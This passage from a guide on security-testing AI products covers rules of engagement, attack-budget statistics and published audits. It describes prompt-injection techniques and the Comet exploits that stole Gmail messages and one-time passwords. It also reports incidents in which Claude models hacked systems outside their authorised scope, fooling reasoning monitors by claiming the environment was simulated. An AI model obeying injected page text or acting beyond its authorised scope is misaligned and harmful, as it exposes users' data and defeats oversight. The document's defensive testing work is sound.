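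These models were trying to hack, and Anthropic had removed the safeguards that would normally have blocked its models from doing so. The shop's support agent is much less likely to attack a stranger's server, but the shop could easily make the same kind of set-up error, such as leaving the test copy connected to the real payment system. Before testing starts, the engineer requests a refund and checks that no money moves, then has the agent email an unlisted address and checks that nothing arrives.

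### AI agents as testers

The danger is greater if the shop uses an AI agent for some of the exploration. T Y and Nath (2026) argue in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that safeguards designed for chatbots may not be enough for such agents, which read material an attacker may control and turn the model's output into commands. At the shop, the tester's AI agent might open a PDF that he planted the day before and follow the instructions hidden in it.

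Written limits reduce the risk. Anthropic advises testers to phrase them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, a model may treat everything it reaches as part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue. Claude Mythos 5, the model in another incident, stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

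Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents, including a task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In its replication of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In the replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems. Even so, the shop shouldn't rely on instructions alone.

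The shop therefore runs the AI tester on a machine whose firewall allows connections only to the test copy and to the AI tester's own model. An email can reach anyone, so the shop also routes all outgoing mail through a server that delivers only to listed addresses.

If the support agent sends a customer's order to an unlisted address and the test mail server blocks the message, T1 will appear to have failed. The server therefore has to keep blocked messages, and the tester counts this message as a successful attack because the block won't exist after release.

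A monitor should compare the AI tester's connections and tool calls with the list of targets, whatever reasons the tester gives for them. Anthropic found that monitors reading a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they would have accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A person could approve each command instead, as in PentestGPT, a testing tool that T Y and Nath describe. That would suit a short test, but someone who has to approve hundreds of commands will probably stop reading them carefully.

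T Y and Nath also list persistent memory among the features that expose testing agents to attack. The shop requires the AI tester to start with an empty memory, and the testing company deletes whatever the tester has stored after the test so that nothing from the shop reaches the company's next client.

### When to stop

A rule such as "stop if anything goes wrong" leaves too much to judgement. The shop lists events that a tester or a piece of software can recognise:

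- A real customer's details appear anywhere in the test.
- A message, connection or payment reaches something outside the list of targets.
- Spending on the model reaches £500.
- The test copy stops responding while an AI tester is working.
- Somebody else appears to be attacking the system.
- The tester can't reach the engineer or her deputy.

Finding a serious flaw is not one of the listed events that stop the test. The tester reports the flaw the same day and carries on, unless continuing would cause one of those events.

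When the tester is an AI rather than a person who can stop himself, software has to stop it. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, longer than one person can watch closely. The shop's monitor blocks the action, ends the run and phones the engineer. She preserves the logs, finds out what happened and gives written permission before anyone restarts the test.

If the test reaches an outside organisation, the shop must tell that organisation. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to contact hadn't detected the activity. The rules of engagement therefore name the person at the shop who will notify any affected organisation.

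## Measuring controls that fail only some of the time

The rules of engagement specify what the tester may attack, but not how many attempts he needs. Suppose he hides an instruction in an email, and C1, the injection filter, withholds it. He has learned only that C1 caught one email, because a filter that missed nine attacks in ten would still give him that result one time in ten.

Tests of conventional software usually compare the output with a single correct answer. The security company NVISO argues that testers of AI systems have to set bounds on behaviour instead. For C1, a suitable bound might be "fewer than 1 in 100 of these attacks get through", and the tester needs to run enough attacks to support it.

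C2, the reply-address control, needs a different approach because it is a fixed check in code. The tester learns no more from sending it the same request 200 times than from sending it once. If C2 has a flaw, it probably involves a kind of request that its developer didn't consider, such as one with an extra address in the "Cc" line. Hundreds of attacks on the model might never produce such a request, so the tester reads the code, lists every way a request could name a recipient, and sends one handwritten request for each.

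### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 5%, 60 attempts would all fail only 4.6% of the time. A tester who sees 60 failures in 60 attempts can therefore reasonably rule out a success rate of 5% or more.

To find the exact cut-off, he sets the chance of seeing nothing but failures to 5% and solves for *p*:

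(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper bound on the success rate at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n*, the number of attempts, is more than a few dozen.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

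If a supplier reports that 60 attacks all failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 4.9%. Claiming a rate under 1% with the same confidence takes 299 attacks that all fail. The bound isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. The 95% means that if testers used this method on many systems, the true rate would lie above the bound in at most 5% of cases.

Repeating an attack only a few times reveals little about how often it succeeds. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, tested 3,250 attack scenarios on AI agents and ran each one three times to check for consistent results. If an attack fails all three times, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 63%. The researchers could average over thousands of scenarios, but the shop has only a few that matter and needs a reliable figure for each.

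### Deciding what counts as a success

The attack success rate depends on which of the attacker's tasks the tester counts. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments in which hidden text told an agent to carry out one of five tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The worst was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others, and CAISI warns that the low rate for data theft is no reason to dismiss it. The shop should likewise report T1, the theft of a customer's order, separately from T2, the unearned refund.

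Before testing T1, the shop writes down what counts as a successful attempt. An attempt succeeds if another customer's name, address or purchases reach a mailbox the tester controls, or would have if the test mail server hadn't blocked the message. The tester checks the outgoing mail, not the wording of the agent's reply, because the agent could answer the customer politely and accurately while also emailing her order to a stranger.

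Defining what counts as a failure before testing prevents a later argument with C1's owner, who will prefer the lower failure rate. If 14 of 200 attempts deliver a customer's address and another six reveal only that she has placed an order, the rate is 7% or 10%, depending on whether those six count.

The tester also has to decide which attempts to leave out. If the provider's server timed out during 40 of 200 attempts, those 40 attacks never reached the model. If none of the other 160 succeeded, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.9%, not the 1.5% calculated from all 200.

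When an attack runs but fails, it helps to record why. Gasmi and colleagues measured agents' refusal rates as well as attack success rates, which separates attacks the agent recognised from those that broke down for technical reasons. An attack might fail only because of a mistyped order number, which the attacker can correct.

### Two hundred attempts at T1

The tester measures T1 through a route from his own threat list. He sends an email with a customer's ticket number in the subject line, which adds the email to her ticket. Hidden text in the email instructs the model to send her order to the tester's address. C4, the record filter, stays on but doesn't block this route.

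He writes 40 versions of the text, using C1's live scores to reword them. He then sends each version five times in each of three settings, for 200 attempts per setting.

| Setting (invented) | Successes in 200 attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 off | 84 | 42% |
| C1 on, C2 off | 14 | 7% |
| C1 and C2 on | 0 | 0%, with an upper bound of 1.5% |

The 84 successes with both controls off make the zero at the bottom believable. Without them, a misspelt address or a disconnected mailbox could explain why nothing arrived. For the same reason, Gasmi and colleagues ran configurations they knew were vulnerable.

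C1 reduces the number of successful attacks from 84 to 14, so it prevents five out of six. That is useful, but well short of what the claim that C1 catches 95% of attacks might suggest. The claim concerns the shop's 400 stored attacks, while the tester wrote his to get past the filter. He also reruns the stored attacks, because the claim may be true of them. The 7% becomes an open item whatever the result.

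With only 14 successes, the 7% is itself uncertain. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 11%.

The zero is weaker evidence about C2 than it appears. With C1 on, only about 14 of the 200 attempts would have got as far as a message to the tester's address, so C2 had about 14 chances to fail. Zero failures in 14 chances gives an upper bound of 19% on how often C2 fails when the shop needs it. If the tester switched off C1 and left C2 on, about 84 attempts would get that far, and zero failures would lower the bound to 3.5%.

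This is why testers switch off one control at a time as well as all of them together. For C2, the tester can skip the extra 200 attempts because he can answer the question better using the code and his handwritten requests. He would need the extra attempts if C2 were a second model-based filter.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

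1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With C2 off, a 7% success rate per try means that at least one of 20 tries gets past C1 about 77% of the time. C6, the rate limit, accepts 20 emails an hour from one address, so someone willing to keep sending would probably get past C1 within an hour. If the true rate is 4%, the chance over 20 tries is 56%, and at 11% it is 90%.

Even if no attack succeeds in testing with both controls on, the tester can't rule out a success rate of 1.5%, which would give an attacker a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

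Researchers and developers have measured how repeated attempts affect the success of attacks on real agents. CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times. Several later figures come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts on that model, and VentureBeat reports results for up to 200 on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has newer figures for Opus 5. The last column of the table applies the retry formula to the success rate for one attempt.

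| System and source | One try | Measured after more tries | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, no added safeguards, VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
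| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |

The tests used different attacks and tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In every row, attackers succeeded much more often when they could try repeatedly, so a buyer who saw only the single-try figure would underestimate the risk.

Success also rose more slowly than the formula predicts, because the attempts weren't independent. Some attacks work almost every time, and others never work no matter how often they are repeated. If four of CAISI's five tasks always succeeded within 25 tries and the fifth never did, more tries would not raise the average success rate above 80%.

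The shop's results have the same pattern. All 14 successes with C1 on came from three of the 40 versions. Two worked five times out of five, and one worked four times. An attacker who picked one of the 40 at random and sent it 20 times would succeed only about 7.5% of the time. An attacker who sent 20 different versions once each would succeed about 86% of the time. The formula's 77% is wrong for both attackers but much closer for the one who varies his text, and the shop should plan for that attacker.

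Repetition also weakens the upper bound. If the five copies of each version always gave the same result, the tester's 200 attempts would count as only 40, and zero successes would give an upper bound of 7.2%. His report should give the number of different versions next to the number of attempts.

### Attacks that nobody tried

The tester chose his 40 versions because he thought they would work. They aren't a random sample, so the 7% doesn't predict what share of real attacks will get past C1. Someone using a copied prompt will probably succeed less often than that, and a specialist with a month to work on it will probably succeed more often.

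The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. None of the 40 versions used an external image in the reply to leak the customer's details, a route C2 wouldn't block. After 200 failed attacks with both controls on, the shop knows no more about this route than before.

Anthropic's September system card shows how much an attack success rate can change when only the attacker changes. Shade, made by the security company Gray Swan, is attack software that learns from its attempts. Across 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, 2.68% of its attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 when the model was allowed to reason before answering. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded on the same scenarios.

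Anthropic considers this a very permissive test, because the stronger Shade had trained on the scenarios used to score it. Real attackers seldom know a system that well, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. The objection is fair, so 90.93% is a poor forecast of what will happen to a business that uses the model. But CAISI's team developed its attacks on one set of tasks and scored them on another, and its best new attack still succeeded 81% of the time against a model from October 2024, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. Newer models resist attacks better, but their test results still depend on who is attacking.

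CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts on 13 models and found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was less likely. The shop's tester can therefore start with published attacks on robust models and adapt them.

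Willison (2026) discusses 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection, which by the formula give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. He still sees no guarantee against "someone with a more sophisticated approach", and advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage. Leaking a home address is irreversible, so the shop should rely on C2 and C4, not C1, to protect addresses.

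### Why failure rates don't multiply

Testing each control separately and multiplying the results can underestimate how many attacks will succeed. C1 is claimed to miss 5% of attacks, and the model obeys 42% of the tester's attacks when no control blocks them. Multiplying these rates predicts that 2.1% of attacks will succeed, or about four in 200, but the tester succeeded 14 times.

The tester can explain the difference from C1's log. The filter let through 40 of the 200 emails (20%) because he had written them to evade it. The model then obeyed 14 of those 40 (35%), and 35% of 20% is 7%. Multiplying the rates works only if the second rate is measured on attacks that have already passed the first control. Gasmi and colleagues define the success rate of a chain of attacks in this way, with the chance of each step depending on the steps before it. But to measure that second rate, the tester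 has to run the controls together, which already gives him the combined result.

The same trick may defeat more than one layer of defense, even though developers often describe layers as independent. In some products, Anthropic combines probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic reasons that because the layers act at different points, an attack must "defeat both independently to succeed". An attack does have to defeat both, but an instruction written to look like a routine part of the job, for example, might do so. Anthropic's test of the two layers together is stronger evidence than this reasoning. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Counting each scenario as one trial gives an upper bound of 2.3% for those attacks.

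The probes have no single failure rate that can be multiplied by a model's own failure rate. Against the stronger version of Shade, they cut the attack success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, removing four-fifths of the successes. On Claude Sonnet 5, they cut it from 19.47% to 15.76%, removing less than one-fifth. Perhaps the attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 were also the hardest for the probes to detect.

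A control can even weaken another. Anthropic uses a classifier to flag dangerous hacking requests and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with the original Shade, the classifier sent 95% of the requests that got a valid response to Opus 4.8, which was more vulnerable to prompt injection. Prompt injection succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

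Because the classifier selected which requests to pass on, the 369 requests may have contained easier attacks. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, but it does show that testing a model alone can lead to wrong conclusions about the product.

### Setting an attack budget

An attack success rate means little without the attack budget, which states how many attempts the attacker gets, how much time and money he may spend, and what he knows about the system. The shop fixes its 200 attempts per setting in advance because choosing when to stop during the test can skew the rate. A tester who stopped at his first success, on the third try, would report a rate of 33%, and one who kept going until he saw a long run of failures could make almost any filter look good.

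Each attempt costs the shop about 20p in calls to the model (an invented figure), so the 600 attempts behind the claim that fewer than 2% of these attacks work cost £120. Supporting a claim that fewer than 0.1% work would take 2,995 attempts without a success and cost £599, more than the £500 spending limit for the entire test.

Different budgets also make published figures hard to compare. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, while attacks on the system that operated a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try. VentureBeat also notes that the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services, and gives a robustness score where higher is better. That score isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's attack success rates, because Anthropic tested adaptive attacks on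 different parts of the product.

The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. With the original Shade, only 2.68% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The rate per attempt suits a business whose attackers get one chance before someone notices them. The rate per scenario is more relevant to the shop, since nobody on its support team reported the tester's eight suspicious emails on his uninformed day.

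The shop can also reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. If staff blocked a sender after three suspicious emails, an attacker with a 7% chance per try would succeed about 20% of the time before losing the address, instead of 77% over 20 tries. He could open another account, but he would need a new one after every three suspicious emails, and the blocked addresses would give the shop a warning it doesn't get now.

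### Errors by automated judges

Testers have to decide whether each attempt succeeded. When there are thousands of attempts, they often use another language model, known as an automated judge, which also makes mistakes.

Gasmi and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-R1 as their judge and compared its decisions with those of human experts on 300 cases. They measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, which they describe as strong agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If the judge and the experts each called about 70% of cases successful, roughly the rate in the study, a kappa of 0.84 means that they disagreed on about 20 of the 300.

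That is accurate enough to compare two designs whose success rates differ by about 11 percentage points, as in this study. It may not be accurate enough for the shop, where successes are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successes and misses 10% of real ones. With both controls on, the judge would report about four successes when there were none. With C1 alone, it would report about 16 (8.2%) instead of 14.

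If the tester knows the judge's error rates, he can correct for them on average:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

For C1, (8.2% − 2%) ÷ 88% gives back the 7%. But he knows the judge's error rates only from a sample of checked cases, and it may do worse on attacks unlike those in the sample. Gasmi and colleagues also found that their judge was more conservative than people in borderline cases, which they considered desirable. Presumably it counted more of these cases as successful attacks. That is the safer mistake when looking for flaws, but it still distorts a measured rate.

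False alarms are easy to remove because a person can read every reported success. Missed successes are harder to find. If someone rereads 60 of 200 reported failures and finds no mistakes, the other 140 could still include as many as eight real successes.

A test's settings need checking as well as its results. Gray Swan found that, in tests for earlier system cards, Claude 5 models could reason before answering in runs labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed. The September card contains corrected figures. The shop's tester therefore copies the model version and settings for each run from the logs, not from his plan.

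For T1, he doesn't need an automated judge, because a short program can search his mailbox and the blocked messages for the unique phrase in each false customer record. Anthropic also used programs to check for success in its browser scenarios. A search for exact words would miss an address that the model had translated or encoded, so he also reads every message that the agent tried to send to his mailbox. There shouldn't be any such messages with both controls on, and even with both off there are few enough to read in an afternoon.

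## Published tests of AI products before release

The shop's results are invented, but some companies have let their testers publish what they found in real AI products. Perplexity did so for its Comet browser, Meta for WhatsApp's message summaries, and Google for its Private AI Compute service. Outsiders can use these accounts to try to match a threat with the control meant to stop it and with a test result.

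### The threat model for Comet

Comet is Perplexity's web browser with an AI assistant in a sidebar. The assistant can read the open page, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Before the launch, Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test Comet. Trail of Bits carried out the test in April 2025 and described it in February 2026 in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*.

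The testers started from Trail of Bits' own threat modelling method, TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). As Trail of Bits (2025) explains it, reviewers list the system's components and draw a trust boundary wherever a control governs, or should govern, a connection between them. Components that share the same boundaries form a trust zone. The reviewers then match connections, especially those that cross a boundary, with the attackers who might use them, and call each match a threat actor path. They use these paths to write threat scenarios, each describing how an attacker could exploit one connection between two components across a boundary.

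A lightweight TRAIL model stops there, and clients often use it to choose what a later review should cover. In a comprehensive model, the reviewers investigate further and rate each problem by how severe it is and how hard it is to exploit.

Comet's threat model had two main trust zones: the user's computer, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools connected the two zones. One tool could fetch a stranger's web page, and another could open sites where the user had already logged in. Even though each tool worked as intended, together they could connect the stranger's page to the user's private data.

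The testers used these paths to develop attacks with a single goal, stealing the user's Gmail messages when the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled. This goal is close to the shop's T1, and success is easy to recognise by checking whether the messages reached the attacker's server. The published results don't cover other goals, such as making a purchase in the user's name.

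The testers found four techniques and built five working exploits from them.

| Technique | What the page pretended | Exploits that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation instructions | That the assistant had to follow certain steps to summarise the page | 3 |
| Fake security mechanisms | That a security check required the assistant to act | 2 |
| Fake system instructions | That some of its text came from the system's operator | 2 |
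| Fake user request | That some of its text came from the user | 1 |

Three of the exploits combined two techniques. One of these presented supposed permission from the user on a first page, then relied on it on a second. A filter that checked each page separately might block neither.

### An exploit that needed its typing errors

One of the fake system messages contained three words that the testers had accidentally misspelled. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits concluded that the exploit worked only with the errors.

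The account doesn't include how many times the testers ran each version. If the exploit worked half the time regardless of spelling, one run of each version would produce a success with the spelling errors and a failure without them a quarter of the time. With five runs of each, five successes with the errors and five failures without them would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. Ten runs could therefore be enough to show that the spelling mattered.

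If the typing errors did matter, a tester who typed more carefully would have recorded a failed attack. Perplexity might then have taken the failure as evidence that its assistant could recognise fake system messages, when the assistant had recognised only one wording of one message.

Testers should save the exact text of a successful attack, including any errors. If someone corrects the text before the retest, the attack may fail even though the weakness remains. The retest should also include variations of the attack, because a developer can block the saved text without fixing the weakness.

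### Comet after release

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the published account that the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Comet came out in July 2025, and within weeks another company found a similar attack.

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building its own agent, examined Perplexity's Comet browser for comparison. Brave hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's website, requested a one-time password, and read the password in the user's Gmail. It then posted the email address and password as a reply to the comment, where an attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

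| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Trail of Bits tests Comet |
| 25 July 2025 | Brave finds the summary attack and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the report and makes a first fix |
| 28 July 2025 | Brave retests and finds the fix incomplete |
| 13 August 2025 | Brave tests again, and the flaw appears to be gone |
| 20 August 2025 | Brave publishes, later finds that Perplexity still hasn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reports it again |
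| 1 October 2025 | Brave reports a second attack, which uses screenshots |
| 21 October 2025 | Brave publishes the screenshot attack |
| February 2026 | Trail of Bits publishes its account of the April test |

The second attack hid instructions in text too faint for a person to notice. If the user took a screenshot of the page and asked Comet about it, the assistant read the instructions and followed them. The timeline in Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* lists no reply or fix from Perplexity, though there may have been one.

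Brave had a commercial interest in finding faults with Comet, but PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that several research organisations disclosed serious flaws in the browser between August and October 2025.

Brave's retests show that a prompt injection vulnerability considered patched can still be exploitable. The team found nothing wrong on 13 August but reversed that conclusion after further testing. The first conclusion may have been accurate for the attacks the team had tried by then.

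### What the later attacks reveal about the first test

The evidence suggests that Trail of Bits' April test found the same kind of attack that Brave found three months later. Both teams used a request for a summary to reach the user's Gmail. Brave blamed Comet for passing page text to its model without separating it from the user's request, and Trail of Bits recommends that separation.

Something probably went wrong between the finding and the launch. Perplexity may have blocked the five exploits without fixing their common cause, fixed the cause only partly, or undone a good fix with a later change. The published account doesn't describe the fixes or any retest, so an outsider can't tell which. "These gaps" could mean the five exploits, the four techniques or the underlying weakness, so closing them may not have fixed the weakness.

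Brave's reports also do not show that the test was a waste of money, since Comet might have been much easier to attack without it. To find out, someone would have to run the five April exploits against the version that Perplexity launched, and neither company has published such a result.

The public accounts don't show whether the April version could read screenshots, which the screenshot attack required. If Perplexity added the feature later, the April testers could not have found the attack, and the threat model needed updating, as Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) recommends whenever a change adds a component, a kind of attacker or a connection between zones. If the feature was already there, the testers either missed the attack or left it out of their published account.

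### Perplexity's later defences

By December 2025, Perplexity had published BrowseSafe, a research project on detecting prompt injection in web pages. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* describes a design that treats all web content as untrusted. A fast classifier checks the content, and a larger reasoning model takes over when the classifier's result is uncertain. Perplexity then uses the borderline cases to retrain the system.

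According to AiNews' *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents*, BrowseSafe reached an F1 score of about 0.91. F1 combines precision and recall, and if the two were equal here, BrowseSafe would miss about 9% of the attacks in the test set. Perplexity found that adding three harmless texts that resembled prompts cut accuracy from 90% to 81%, nearly doubling the error rate. Ordinary web pages contain plenty of such text, so testing a detector only on pages without it would overstate its accuracy.

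In addition to detection, Perplexity's Comet asks the user to confirm sensitive actions such as sending an email or placing an order, according to Evoke Security (2025), a company that sells AI security. The value of this control depends on which actions count as sensitive. In the April exploits, the assistant submitted the stolen messages to the attacker's website rather than emailing them, so a control that covered only outgoing email would have missed the theft.

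A restriction on what the assistant can open would be harder for an attacker to get around by changing the wording of an attack. Trail of Bits recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs, and Chaikin and Sahib question whether a browser needs access to the user's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. If Comet's software had blocked Gmail whenever the assistant was summarising a page, neither the April exploits nor Brave's Reddit attack would have reached the user's inbox.

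### WhatsApp's Private Processing

The Comet testers chose an attacker's goal. In two other published reviews, the developer's own security claims did much more to set the scope.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but a phone can't easily run a large model to summarise them. Meta therefore built Private Processing, which sends the messages to a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the hardware isolates from the server's operator. Before sending anything, the phone checks an attestation, which is a signed report of the software running there.

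The three main claims in Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) are that no other system, including Meta's, can access the messages during processing, that any attempt to change this must either shut the system down or become publicly discoverable, and that outsiders must be able to verify both guarantees.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Trail of Bits review whose first question was whether the system met Meta's design goals. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025. They spent two of those weeks on a design review that produced a lightweight threat model, six on the infrastructure and four on the application's code. They had the source code and access to the machines.

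The threat model lists 15 scenarios in scope, and Meta engineers are among the possible attackers in 12 of them. It excludes another seven, including specialised physical attacks on the processors and collusion between Meta's staff and the outside companies that help run the service. It also excludes prompt injection by a WhatsApp user trying to get round the model's guardrails or reveal its instructions.

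That last exclusion is reasonable in a review of whether Meta can read people's messages. But someone who sees that WhatsApp's AI feature had a security review might assume that the reviewers tried to fool the AI. Neither list includes a person who words a message to distort the recipient's summary.

The review produced 28 findings, and the consultants later spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes.

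| Severity | Unresolved | Partly resolved | Resolved | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 16 | 28 |

An outsider can trace some of these findings from a claim to a retest. For example, Meta claims that it can't direct a chosen user's messages to a particular machine. The threat is that a group of its engineers could compromise one machine and send a target's messages to it. One control is anonymous tokens, which let a phone use the service without identifying its owner.

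The consultants found that Meta's server could give each phone a different encryption key and later recognise the phone by its key. Phones now fetch the keys from an outside company, Fastly, and the consultants marked the finding as resolved. Two informational findings about the same claim remain open. One is that an engineer could narrow down a target by region and request timing. Meta replied that this would be difficult once many people used the service.

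For most of the published fixes, the consultants report checking changes to code or settings. For one flaw, in which a check could fail without stopping the system, they also report a test showing that the program no longer starts if the check fails. The test is stronger evidence because it shows what the control did.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) opens by mentioning several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, "all of which Meta has patched". This is more confident than the table above, and the paper gives the full count only later. Two high-severity findings were still only partly resolved. The system couldn't fully verify the origin and integrity of the processors it trusted, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the published software from its source code to check that the two matched. The opening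 may refer only to some of the flaws, but a reader who stopped there would get too favourable a view.

NCC Group reviewed WhatsApp's summaries separately. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that the review took 115 person-days. heise online's *Writing Help* adds NCC Group's 21 findings to Trail of Bits' 28 and reports 49 vulnerabilities. That total may be too high, because 12 of Trail of Bits' findings were informational and the two teams may have reported some of the same flaws.

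### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute also moves AI work from a phone to a data centre, and aims to keep the data as private as if it had never left the phone. NCC Group reviewed it between April and September 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* why nobody can fully meet that aim. The model has to process readable data on chips that Google designs, so Google as an organisation could always build in a way to extract it. The practical goal was to protect users from a rogue employee.

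Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public report. They reviewed the overall architecture, the encryption, the server that phones connect to, and the relay that hides users' internet addresses. They also looked at crash records, a log of approved software and the rules on outgoing data. The scope excluded the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that isolates some of the servers.

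The testers reported 11 findings, of which three were medium severity, four low and four informational. The most important for privacy was that an insider might identify a user by matching the times of requests at different servers. Google called the risk theoretical because so many people use the service at once. All 11 findings have the status "Reported", and the public report doesn't include a retest. Google said it was working on fixes.

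NCC Group's review tested Google's claim that its programs don't save a copy of their memory when they crash, since the copy might contain users' data. The consultants didn't have the access to check this themselves, so Google showed them a crash in each of the three main programs by screen share, and no copy appeared. However, the crash tool displayed the programs' error messages, which might also contain private data. Google later said that its software removes such data from the messages, and NCC Group had to rely on that statement.

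The evidence is weaker in other parts of the report. The consultants gave a "light-touch review" to more than 370 services the system can contact, and some of the links they needed returned nothing. They claim full coverage in the section on these components, but its subsections list several things they couldn't verify. They also rate a group of denial-of-service problems as low risk in the executive summary, but rate two of them as medium in the table of findings.

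Google states that an external auditor has validated its system design against strict privacy and security guidelines. NCC Group, which reviewed the design, concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data, except the risk from a decision by Google "as a whole organization". It also recommended dynamic testing, or running the system to see whether its controls work as designed. Google's statement covers only the design, so it isn't evidence that the controls work in the running service.

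### How far each report can be traced

| | Comet | WhatsApp (Trail of Bits) | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the published scope | One attack goal | Meta's privacy claims and 15 scenarios | Google's privacy goal and a list of components |
| Main exclusions | None stated | Prompt injection, specialised physical attacks, collusion with outside companies | Phone apps, AMD-based platform |
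| Effort | Not stated | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 days checking fixes | 100 person-days |
| Results | 5 exploits, no severity ratings | 28 findings, 8 of them high | 11 findings, none above medium |
| Status after retest | No retest published | 16 resolved, 4 partly, 8 unresolved | No retest published |

Readers can't rank the products by these counts, because the two companies define severity levels differently and the testers examined different things. The WhatsApp team also had to consider Meta engineers with physical access to the machines.

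The Comet account links a threat to a result but doesn't identify any control that the five exploits had to get past, so another developer can't use it to judge whether a particular control works. NCC Group's report on Google names many controls and explains their purpose, but it goes no further than listing the reported problems.

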